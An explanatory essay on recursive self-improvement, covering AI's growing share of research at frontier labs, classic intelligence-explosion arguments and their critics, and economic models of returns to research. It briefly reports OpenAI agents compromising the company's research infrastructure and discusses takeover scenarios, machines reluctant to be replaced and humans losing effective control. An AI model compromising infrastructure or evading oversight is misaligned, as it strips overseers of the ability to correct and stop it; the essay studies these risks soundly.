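# AI that builds better AI: recursive self-improvement, takeoff speed and human control

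## What recursive self-improvement means and how AI models are made

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help make better AI systems, which then help make even better ones. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". It remained a thought experiment for decades, but by 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable AI models (the "frontier" models), were handing much of their programming and experimenting to AI agents, which are models that write and run code by themselves, sometimes for hours.

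In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez describes the basic worry about using AI to make AI. If a company can pass a large share of its coding and experiments to its AI, the next model arrives sooner. That model does even more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still, and people have less and less time to check each model before it starts helping to build its successor. Whether this happens depends a good deal on how a company makes a model, because AI has taken over some parts of that work but does very little of others.

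### How a company makes a frontier model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers (its weights) that a training program adjusts, a little at a time, until the model does well on its training tasks. Making one takes ideas, small experiments, data, long pretraining, then reinforcement learning, testing and release, though real projects don't follow this sequence so neatly. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI tried to list everything that AI researchers do. The list has over sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Epoch AI chose not to sort the tasks by training stage, partly because jobs like writing experiment code turn up at every stage.

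A new model starts with proposals, such as a different network structure or a way of doing the same arithmetic with less computation. In late 2026, deciding which proposals to test is still mainly a human job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its coding agents wrote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) similarly reports that the company's model Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing the goal. Agents do propose their own experiments within problems that people have set.

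Researchers rarely try an untested idea on a full-size model, because a full training run costs too much. They test it on small models and scale up what works. All of this uses *compute*, or computing power. Training compute is used to produce the finished model, experimental compute to try out ideas, and inference compute to run existing models, including the agents that do research. Experiments take a large share of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs.

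The experimental stage is also the one AI has changed most. Agents write the code, launch the runs, time them, rewrite the code and try again. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted in May 2026. This help is usually measured as *uplift*, which is how many times as much a person or team gets done with AI as without it. Programming is only part of a company's work, so an uplift of 4 for a programmer does not make the whole company four times faster. Many uplift figures are also based on employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them, and Anthropic thinks its employees' estimates were somewhat high.

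Pretraining also needs an enormous amount of text and code, which engineers collect, filter and clean. Later training needs problems whose answers a program can check. Models increasingly produce some of this data. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) mentions a research system called SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data and then trains on it.

In pretraining, the longest and most expensive run for many models, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across that whole stock of data. People decide which of the tested ideas go into the run and whether it is worth the chips it would use. Agents help keep the run going. In one example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude tried one setting after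 another, isolated the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimated that the same work would normally take two to three days.

*Algorithmic efficiency* is higher when a developer needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining score by a factor of 700, or roughly 2.5 per year. Much of the argument about recursive self-improvement depends on algorithmic efficiency, because AI researchers could in principle raise it without more chips.

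The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and the training software strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. Engineers and their agents have to build the practice environments and the scoring rules, and mistakes in either can teach the model the wrong behaviour. People can also stop the process. After OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

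Testing covers what a model can do, what harm it could do, and whether it behaves as its makers intended. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a score. No single benchmark stays informative for long, so Epoch AI combines many of them into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* counts 37 benchmarks in the ECI. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. AI also does some of the checking. An AI reviewer now reads each proposed change to Anthropic's code for bugs and security flaws. People still review code too, but their review has become a bottleneck because agents produce code faster than people can read it.

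People decide whether to release a model at both companies, at least formally. OpenAI says people still choose whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. But a company can use a model to help build its successor well before the public sees the first model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the models behind Anthropic's recent speed-up were unreleased and used only inside the company.

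Outside observers describe a similar division of labour. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* described people as selecting the research goals, validating the results and overseeing the computing infrastructure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risk and had access to Anthropic's internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. According to The Indian Express' summary, the assessment found that human researchers remained in control and AI contributed mostly as a research assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a response included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish read METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important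 contributions to model training on its own. METR's assessment covers one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Epoch AI's task list includes a scale for how much of the work AI does, from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works from end to end with little or no human part). At level 3, AI does large chunks under close direction, and at level 4 it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Anthropic applied the scale to its own work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 Claude had reached level 4 in 26% of the research and development, and level 5 in none of the areas measured. Epoch AI calls such ratings quite subjective, but they are still more exact than saying "AI is building AI".

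### Assistance, full automation and acceleration

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" covers at least three different claims, which people often don't distinguish in everyday use. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) described it as "where AI sort of builds itself leading to a rapid explosion in capabilities". Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reported that some companies count any contribution AI makes to improving models, while others count only AI that pursues this goal fully autonomously.

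The weakest claim is that AI *helps* to make AI. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held by a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines "AI R&D automation" broadly as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development. Nobody disputes that this is happening. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press (in the article that Fortune carried) that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. The problem with such a broad definition, as Cunningham and colleagues note, is that it fits almost any technology, including computers, which people use to design other computers.

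For self-improvement to count as recursive, the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) requires that a gain in a system strengthen its capacity to produce further gains. Repeated optimisation alone does not meet this requirement. An experiment from November 2026 illustrates self-improvement without recursion. Researchers at six American universities let a model edit its own weights, and the best edit raised its accuracy on held-out maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, The Rio Times reported. However, every session began again from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one.

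A much stronger claim is *full automation*, meaning that AI systems do all the work of AI research and development at least as well as human researchers, at no greater cost. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" in roughly this sense, for a system able to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says it has not reached that point. Cunningham and colleagues caution that a company able to automate its research may not do so. Regulation or slow adoption could keep people in the job after AI can do it.

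*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. The condition on inputs matters because a company that doubles its workforce and data centres will probably speed up whether or not it has a self-improvement loop.

AI can help make AI even if neither of the stronger claims is true. Suppose that a round of research takes ten weeks: four of programming, four of waiting for experiments to finish on the chips, and two of deciding what to try next. An AI that programs ten times faster than the staff cuts the round to 6.4 weeks. A later AI that programs instantly cuts it to six, and better programming can't shorten it further. People still do part of the work, and the pace levels off after an initial jump. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. It says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit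 the speed of the whole. The queue for human code review at Anthropic is an example.

The evidence so far does not establish that AI progress at the frontier companies is accelerating in a self-sustaining way. Todd, writing before METR's assessment, judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. METR then estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI, which counts against Todd's more relaxed reading. But Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout, although METR ruled this out as the cause of the speed-up, and over a single year a one-time jump to a faster, steady pace can look much like the start of continuing acceleration. In September, Cunningham and colleagues had estimated that the feedback loop was getting stronger but was still too weak for self-sustaining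 acceleration.

Full automation might not accelerate AI research. If a company replaced every researcher with an AI system of equal skill, speed and cost, the pace of research would not change at first. After that, the pace would depend on how much better each generation is at research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. For example, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency might let the AI researchers work twice as fast, while each doubling takes three times as much work as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the second then takes nine and the third more than thirteen, so progress slows even with no human researchers involved. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes four and a half months and the third less than three and a half, so progress accelerates on the same chips.

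Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* finds it very unclear how much the labour of AI research would speed up even with AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task a remote worker could do, at twice their speed or more. Much would depend on the cost of these systems and on how much research can be done in parallel. Because AI would speed up research substantially before automating it fully, Epoch AI allows that an explosion, on some definitions, could begin while people still do part of the research.

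### Takeoff and human control

*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Writers define fast and slow differently, but roughly speaking, a fast takeoff lasts days to months and a slow one lasts years or decades. The term doesn't specify a cause, so a transition driven by adding more and more chips would also count.

An *intelligence explosion* usually means a very rapid rise in AI capabilities that feeds on itself. Economists sometimes use the term more strictly, and Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. In the example above, the gaps between doublings are six months, then four and a half, with each later gap three-quarters as long as the one before. These gaps sum to 24 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. A real system would run short of some input first. An acceleration that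 sustains itself for a while may therefore end as a growth spurt, after which AI is more capable and progress is slow again.

The loop between AI and AI research raises two separate questions. The first is whether it will set off a takeoff and, if so, how fast. The second is whether people will still direct the process while it runs. People could lose control of gradual progress by delegating one task after another, and they could in principle keep control of a rapid advance if they had prepared for it. *Effective human control* means that people can understand, redirect and stop the development of AI in practice. An engineer who approves a thousand changes that nobody had time to read still has the formal role but little effective control.

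## The argument that a better designer sets off an explosion

The argument for an intelligence explosion is much older than any AI system that could do research. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with the computing pioneer Alan Turing during the Second World War, made it in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could have it design an even better one, and an "explosion" would then clearly occur. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he described how this might come about. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard and then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby. A "further small percentage increase in cost" would get them a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built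 and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

The version that people still quote is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), a paper that later writers usually date to 1965. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
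2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on. (Good leaves this step to the reader.)
5. Conclusion: there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to ...". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that people who quote the passage almost always drop this condition. David Chalmers and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later developed the argument, both leave it out when they quote him. The condition is demanding because people would rely on the machine to tell them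 how to control it, rather than working that out themselves, and they would have to be able to trust its answer.

Good became more pessimistic with age. His 1966 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat got from Good's former assistant, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

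The argument doesn't show that a machine able to design a better one would do so, or that a machine better than people at designing machines could design one better than itself. Good also relied on a guess about how much intelligence extra effort would produce. Another computer pioneer, B. V. Bowden, had objected that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since having children is an easier way to make human brains. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, doubling the cost would probably make it ultraintelligent. Much of the later dispute is about whether guesses of this kind are right.

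### Chalmers's reconstruction

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) tried to show that a machine more intelligent than people could design one more intelligent than itself. He argued that such a machine would be better than people at designing machines, so it could design one more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, the machine it designs would be more intelligent than the first, and the same reasoning applies to the next machine.

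This works only if a better designer can make a more intelligent product, as opposed to making the same product faster or more cheaply. A chess grandmaster is far better at games than a ten-year-old, but at noughts and crosses neither can do better than draw against a careful opponent. Chalmers therefore stated the argument more carefully, using three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Every step of the argument, including the conclusion, carries the condition "absent defeaters":

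1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Conclusion: AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument alone does not predict a fast takeoff. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or simple unwillingness. Making an exception for defeaters deals with the other gap in Good's argument, but it also means that someone can accept the conclusion and still expect that AI++ will never exist.

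Chalmers gives two main arguments that there will be AI. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate a machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100 but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

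The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people get to AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if improving it can produce greater intelligence. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but there is no way to improve the process so that it produces geniuses. Simulating a brain has the same drawback, since a more accurate simulation of an average brain would be no more intelligent than that brain. Machine learning, which companies use to make today's models, is extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Chalmers thinks that even a method that isn't extendible would help researchers find one that is.

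The explosion happens in the step from AI+ to AI++. That step depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose engineers build a machine 10% more intelligent than they are. If the thesis is true, that machine can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, and after *n* generations the newest machine is 1.1ⁿ times as intelligent as the engineers. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, the forty-ninth generation reaches it. The thesis only has to hold for those 49 generations in the kind of system the designers are building, not for ever or for all possible minds.

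Now suppose that the gains shrink. A 10% improvement leads to a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. This is still recursive self-improvement, but it doesn't lead to an explosion, because the machines never get more than about 21% better than the original engineers, however many generations are built.

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replies that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design. His example is that Turing could design a computer, while an average person could design nothing of importance. I think this reply is the weakest part of the paper's case, or at least the part with the least evidence for how much depends on it.

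The comparison gives no reason to expect the fortieth improvement to yield as much as the first. Turing also built on other people's mathematics and engineering. Chalmers later replied to 26 commentaries on the paper and was mildly disappointed that none of them focused on the proportionality thesis.

Some critics deny that intelligence is a single thing. Chalmers answers that the argument doesn't need it to be. It needs one capacity that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can build systems with more still, and increases in that capacity must also lead to increases in others that people care about. He suggests programming ability. This was a good choice, given how much programming AI agents now do, but the argument could fail if AI keeps getting better at programming without getting much better at choosing research goals, where Anthropic still reports large gaps.

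Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might decide against building AI+, or AI+ systems might see that creating successors was not in their interests. Good had worried in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

### Yudkowsky and the returns on thinking

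Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built his version of the argument around self-modification. He used the term *seed AI* for a program that can understand and rewrite its own design, then use the improved design to make further improvements. A seed AI needn't be as intelligent as a person at the start. Chalmers accepts this in principle, though he doubts that many systems below the human level could improve themselves this way.

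Yudkowsky explains why he expected something new from such a program in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of blog posts, mostly from 2008, in which he argued with the economist Robin Hanson. Evolution produced cats and people, but they hardly changed how evolution works. Scientists have transformed what people know, but they still think with much the same brain as the first farmers. In both cases the products improved a great deal while the process that made them stayed nearly fixed. A seed AI would improve the process as well. Yudkowsky expected it to make little progress if it was too weak to improve itself usefully, and to improve explosively if it was above some threshold.

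Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the location of the threshold as a problem of investment. An AI puts some of its thinking into better algorithms or more computing power and gets more thinking in return, which it can reinvest in the same way. He calls the amount it gets back the "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

He illustrates why the exact return matters with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called *k*. The reaction fades if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In Fermi's reactor *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. It grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out after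 a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 counting only the neutrons released immediately, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky uses the reactor to distinguish the size of a return from how quickly it arrives, not to claim that AI must behave like uranium. An AI that rewrites its software can use the gain to improve itself further almost at once, while one that needs better chips may have to wait for a new factory.

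In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Steady improvement takes exponentially more work, so the return on work *w* is only about log(*w*). With base-2 logarithms, a million units of work yields about 20 units of improvement. Adding those 20 units to the original million raises the next result by less than 0.0001, so self-improvement has more or less stopped.

In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it has been, loosely speaking, for the world economy. People have long reinvested their discoveries, which has produced roughly exponential growth. AI gradually raises the growth rate as it gets cheaper and does more of the work, but no single AI contributes more than a small part of the total.

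The "intelligence explosion" is the case in which *k* is well above 1 and the returns arrive quickly. The argument for it comes from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not require exponentially more selection. Human civilisation also achieved compounding growth without enlarging or speeding up human brains, whereas an AI could enlarge or speed up its own.

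This is some evidence against the fizzle, though Yudkowsky warns that his short version of the argument is "incredibly oversimplified". It concerns how hard it was for evolution to produce human brains, but engineers can't infer from that how hard the next improvement will be, particularly for a neural network that works quite differently from a brain and that engineers have already worked on a lot.

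### Can one project run away from the rest?

Hanson did expect rapid change. By Yudkowsky's account, he had predicted in 1998 that the world economy could come to double in between a month and a year. But he doubted that one small team, or one machine, could improve itself in private until it was able to take over the world.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. His real example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools and had a detailed idea of what those tools would look like. In 1968 his team gave a demonstration that showed the public its first computer mouse,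 along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had about as good a head start as anyone could hope for, but the tools didn't make his team radically more productive, even at making tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

Hanson's explanation was that Engelbart had a few key insights, but most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. In that sort of world, a leader has trouble staying far ahead because it depends on suppliers, its ideas leak out and competitors copy what works.

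Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test. Better software helped the team work, but it didn't give anyone a better brain, and people still had to have all the ideas. Hanson objected that he was using concepts economists had spent decades testing on real growth, while Yudkowsky was using a new, untested theory. When Hanson compared that theory with history, it did badly. Yudkowsky had ranked writing among the inventions that changed how people think and so sped everything up. Writing did appear at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help much with growing crops.

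Hanson has the stronger historical argument, but his case combines two claims that need not both be true. Progress may well require thousands of small insights without requiring thousands of separate firms to find them. A company that can run many copies of an AI researcher might produce many of those insights itself, which Engelbart's team could never have done. It would still need what outside users and suppliers provide, including chips. Hanson's argument therefore counts more against a lone program rewriting itself than against a large AI company with a great deal of compute.

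### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, attacked the idea of a general-purpose designer in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always fitted to a particular situation. A human brain placed in the body of an octopus would probably not survive for long, because its instincts and reflexes are suited to a human life. Most of what people can do also depends on things outside their heads, such as language, books, tools and other people. On this view, a brilliant mind that grows up without a civilisation does nothing remarkable, and making a brain better won't achieve much if its surroundings stay the same. Chollet thought that civilisation, rather than the individual brain, improves itself, and that it does so at a fairly steady pace, which science needs ever more effort to keep up.

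An editor of the book that contained Good's 1962 chapter had raised a similar doubt in a note to the chapter, suggesting that human scientists in some very difficult fields might get clues from experiences that nobody could translate into machine language.

Yudkowsky replied to Chollet the same year. He agreed that no mind does well in every conceivable world, but said that an AI only has to do well in this one. Human brains evolved on the savannah and were still good enough to put people on the Moon. In the 2008 debate he had already argued that people overlook what the brain contributes because everyone has one, and that chimpanzees would not get very far if they were told to test their ideas by experiment.

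Both are partly right. A chimpanzee can't learn physics from a library, and a physicist without a library or a laboratory doesn't get much physics done. How much this limits recursive self-improvement depends on which surroundings AI research needs. Much of the research happens on computers, where an AI can run an experiment and read the result without hands or a laboratory, and an AI system in 2026 starts with much of what civilisation has written down. That makes Chollet's objection weaker for AI research than for medicine. But the objection still applies, because the computers are part of the surroundings, and an AI that gets twice as good at designing experiments doesn't thereby get twice as many chips to run them on.

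### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and limits

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will *quickly* become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. This is a stronger claim than the one Chalmers defended. Thorstad argues that it requires implausible assumptions about growth, and that the defences by Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom are not strong enough to outweigh this problem. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs unusually good evidence.

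One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, which leaves the harder ones for the next generation. A more intelligent AI may therefore face a harder problem than its predecessor did, and the added difficulty could cancel out its greater intelligence.

The natural reply is that the research effort could grow too. Chalmers mentions the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff's idea of a "population explosion", in which the number of artificial researchers rises quickly. A company can copy an artificial researcher, unlike a human one. Whether this is enough is a question for the economic models of the feedback loop, and it also depends on having computers to run all the copies.

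Thorstad also points to bottlenecks, like those that kept the earlier ten-week research round from shrinking below six weeks. In reply, supporters of the explosion argument can cite Yudkowsky's remark that an intelligent agent, unlike a pile of uranium, tries to get around obstacles. If experiments are slow, an AI might find smaller ones that give the same information. This is a good reply where a bottleneck can be avoided, but nobody knows how often that will be possible. Some questions about large models may be answerable only by training one.

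Bottlenecks also complicate the phrase "absent defeaters". Chalmers counts resource shortages as defeaters, and he admits that the line is blurry between a system that can't use a capacity it has and one that never had it. If a chip shortage stops the process, his conclusion is still technically true, because it only covers cases without defeaters. Thorstad asks what will actually happen, so the shortage matters as much to him as a flaw in the theory.

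Finally, physics limits how fast a computer can run and how much energy it can use. Chalmers answers that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper bound on intelligence, and Good in 1962 thought it "odds on" that machines faced no ceiling near the human level. The reply is convincing against a ceiling just above human intelligence. It gives less support to the claim that AI will quickly reach 100 times human intelligence, since improvement can slow down long before it reaches any physical limit. A particular way of building AI may also stop producing gains before intelligence reaches its limit, and progress would then have to wait for someone, or some AI, to find another.

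### What the argument leaves open

In 2013, Yudkowsky proposed that people on each side write down the return curve they believe in, so that others could check it against history. He suggested starting with computer chess. If a chess program stays the same and gets exponentially more computing power, its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, rises in a straight line. That line looks like the fizzle when measured in Elo points, but it is exponential growth when measured by a player's expected score relative to the opponent's, which grows tenfold with each extra 400 points. Chess algorithms had also recently been improving much faster than chess hardware, so the returns to computing power alone leave out part of the progress.

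Chalmers noted that if the argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. For AI research, the useful scale would be how much faster a better system finds the next improvement, which researchers would have to measure.

The answer matters a great deal even if the proportionality thesis is true. In the earlier case, 49 generations, each 10% more intelligent than the last, lead to superintelligence. Suppose that each generation also does research 10% faster than the one before, and that the first takes six months to build. The forty-ninth then arrives after about ten years if each new generation needs 5% more research than the last, but after about 86 years if each needs 15% more.

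## When the feedback loop sustains itself

The last calculation depended on how much more research each improvement needs than the one before. Economists built a model of this to study whole economies. In recent years they and others have applied it to AI, and it gives a fairly simple condition for progress to keep speeding up by itself.

### Jones's model of new ideas

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly steady during the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. If each researcher had gone on producing the same percentage gain, growth would have sped up. Jones argued that ideas get harder to find, so it takes more and more researchers to keep technology improving at the same rate.

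When economists apply the model to AI, *A* stands for algorithmic efficiency and *L* for the amount of research labour:

growth of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

"Growth of A" means the amount added to A in a given time, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. Toby Ord explains the two exponents in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The first, λ, is at most 1 and covers the "stepping-on-toes effect", in which researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers produces only about 1.5 times as much progress. The second, β, sets how quickly ideas get harder to find (the "fishing-out effect").

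The equation is easier to read after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

More researchers raise the growth rate, and past progress lowers it. If the number of researchers stays fixed, growth slows as A rises. The growth rate stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as research labour.

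That ratio is the *return to research*, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Most of the dispute about self-sustaining acceleration is about how large this return is. According to Cunningham and colleagues, steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research.

### When AI supplies the researchers

Better technology has increased the number of researchers before, but slowly, by allowing the human population to grow. More people had more ideas. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that, over the last million years, the rate of economic growth was roughly proportional to the population at the time.

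The number of AI researchers can grow much faster. Suppose AI does all the research and the company's stock of chips stays the same. If a new algorithm halves the computing power each AI researcher needs, the company can run twice as many. Research labour is then proportional to A, and replacing L with A in the last equation leaves A^(λ−β). Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

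With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes 5.6 months, the third 5.2 and the tenth 3.2. All the doublings together, however many there are, take no more than about 15 times as long as the first, or seven and a half years.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.75, efficiency never stops improving, but each doubling takes about 1.11 times as long as the one before. The second takes 6.7 months, the third 7.4 and the tenth more than 15.

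The return to research is 1.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. The dividing line is 1, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the same threshold for fully automated research on a constant amount of compute. Researchers usually write the return as *r*. (Ord uses the same letter for the exponent 1+λ−β, which is 1.1 in the first case and 0.85 in the second. Both versions of *r* have their threshold at 1, but they are different numbers.)

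Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion", because the AI researchers get cheaper and more numerous without getting more intelligent. He thinks this makes the model something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. It is a lower bound only if AI can do all of the research, and if more AI researchers are useful without more chips for their experiments.

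The first case reaches infinity partly because of the form of the equation. Ord shows that growth can accelerate forever without going to infinity in finite time. Suppose the growth of A is proportional to A × log(A). Starting from A = 2, if the first doubling takes six months, the next three take about 3.5, 2.5 and 1.9 months. The doubling times keep shrinking, but so gradually that their sum has no limit. Such progress would sustain its own acceleration, but it would not be an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. Jones's equation cannot represent this kind of growth because it only uses fixed powers of A.

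### Estimates of the return to software research

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A "software intelligence explosion" is an intelligence explosion driven only by better algorithms, data and training methods, on fixed hardware.

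Epoch AI's most relevant figure comes from computer vision. The organization estimated that the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. To measure research effort, it counted the distinct people who had published papers involving both computer vision and deep learning. Its median estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4.

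The table adds the other fields that Eth and Davidson considered. In their calculation, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the last. This formula leaves out the stepping-on-toes effect, so for the same *r* it gives larger changes in speed than the worked cases above, but the threshold is the same.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
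| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | 0.61 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 0.59 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but some are weak evidence about language models. Satisfiability solvers and linear programming are methods for logic and optimisation problems that don't typically use deep learning, and the chess programs didn't use it either. The figure for algorithms in general is very rough, and Eth and Davidson warn readers to be especially sceptical of it. It comes from comparing a median improvement of 28% per year with growth of about 7% per year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

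The vision estimate has problems too. It counts authors, which ignores any change in how good the average researcher is. It also measures the cost of training a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running one. Eth and Davidson reply that the two costs have fallen at similar rates. OpenAI had found that efficiency doubled every 15 months for running image-recognition systems and every 16 months for training them.

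Their best guess is that *r* is around 1 to 4, with high uncertainty. This range allows for up to a doubling of the measured values because fine-tuning and other improvements after pretraining multiply the gains from better training algorithms, and perhaps another doubling because new capabilities matter as well as lower costs. Both adjustments are plausible, but they are judgements, and they account for much of the range's shift away from 1.

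Later work hasn't settled the matter. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates the return for vision, reinforcement learning and language models and gets wide ranges on both sides of 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) builds a more detailed model but acknowledges that the model draws heavily on the same Epoch AI estimates as Eth and Davidson's, so it isn't independent evidence that *r* is high.

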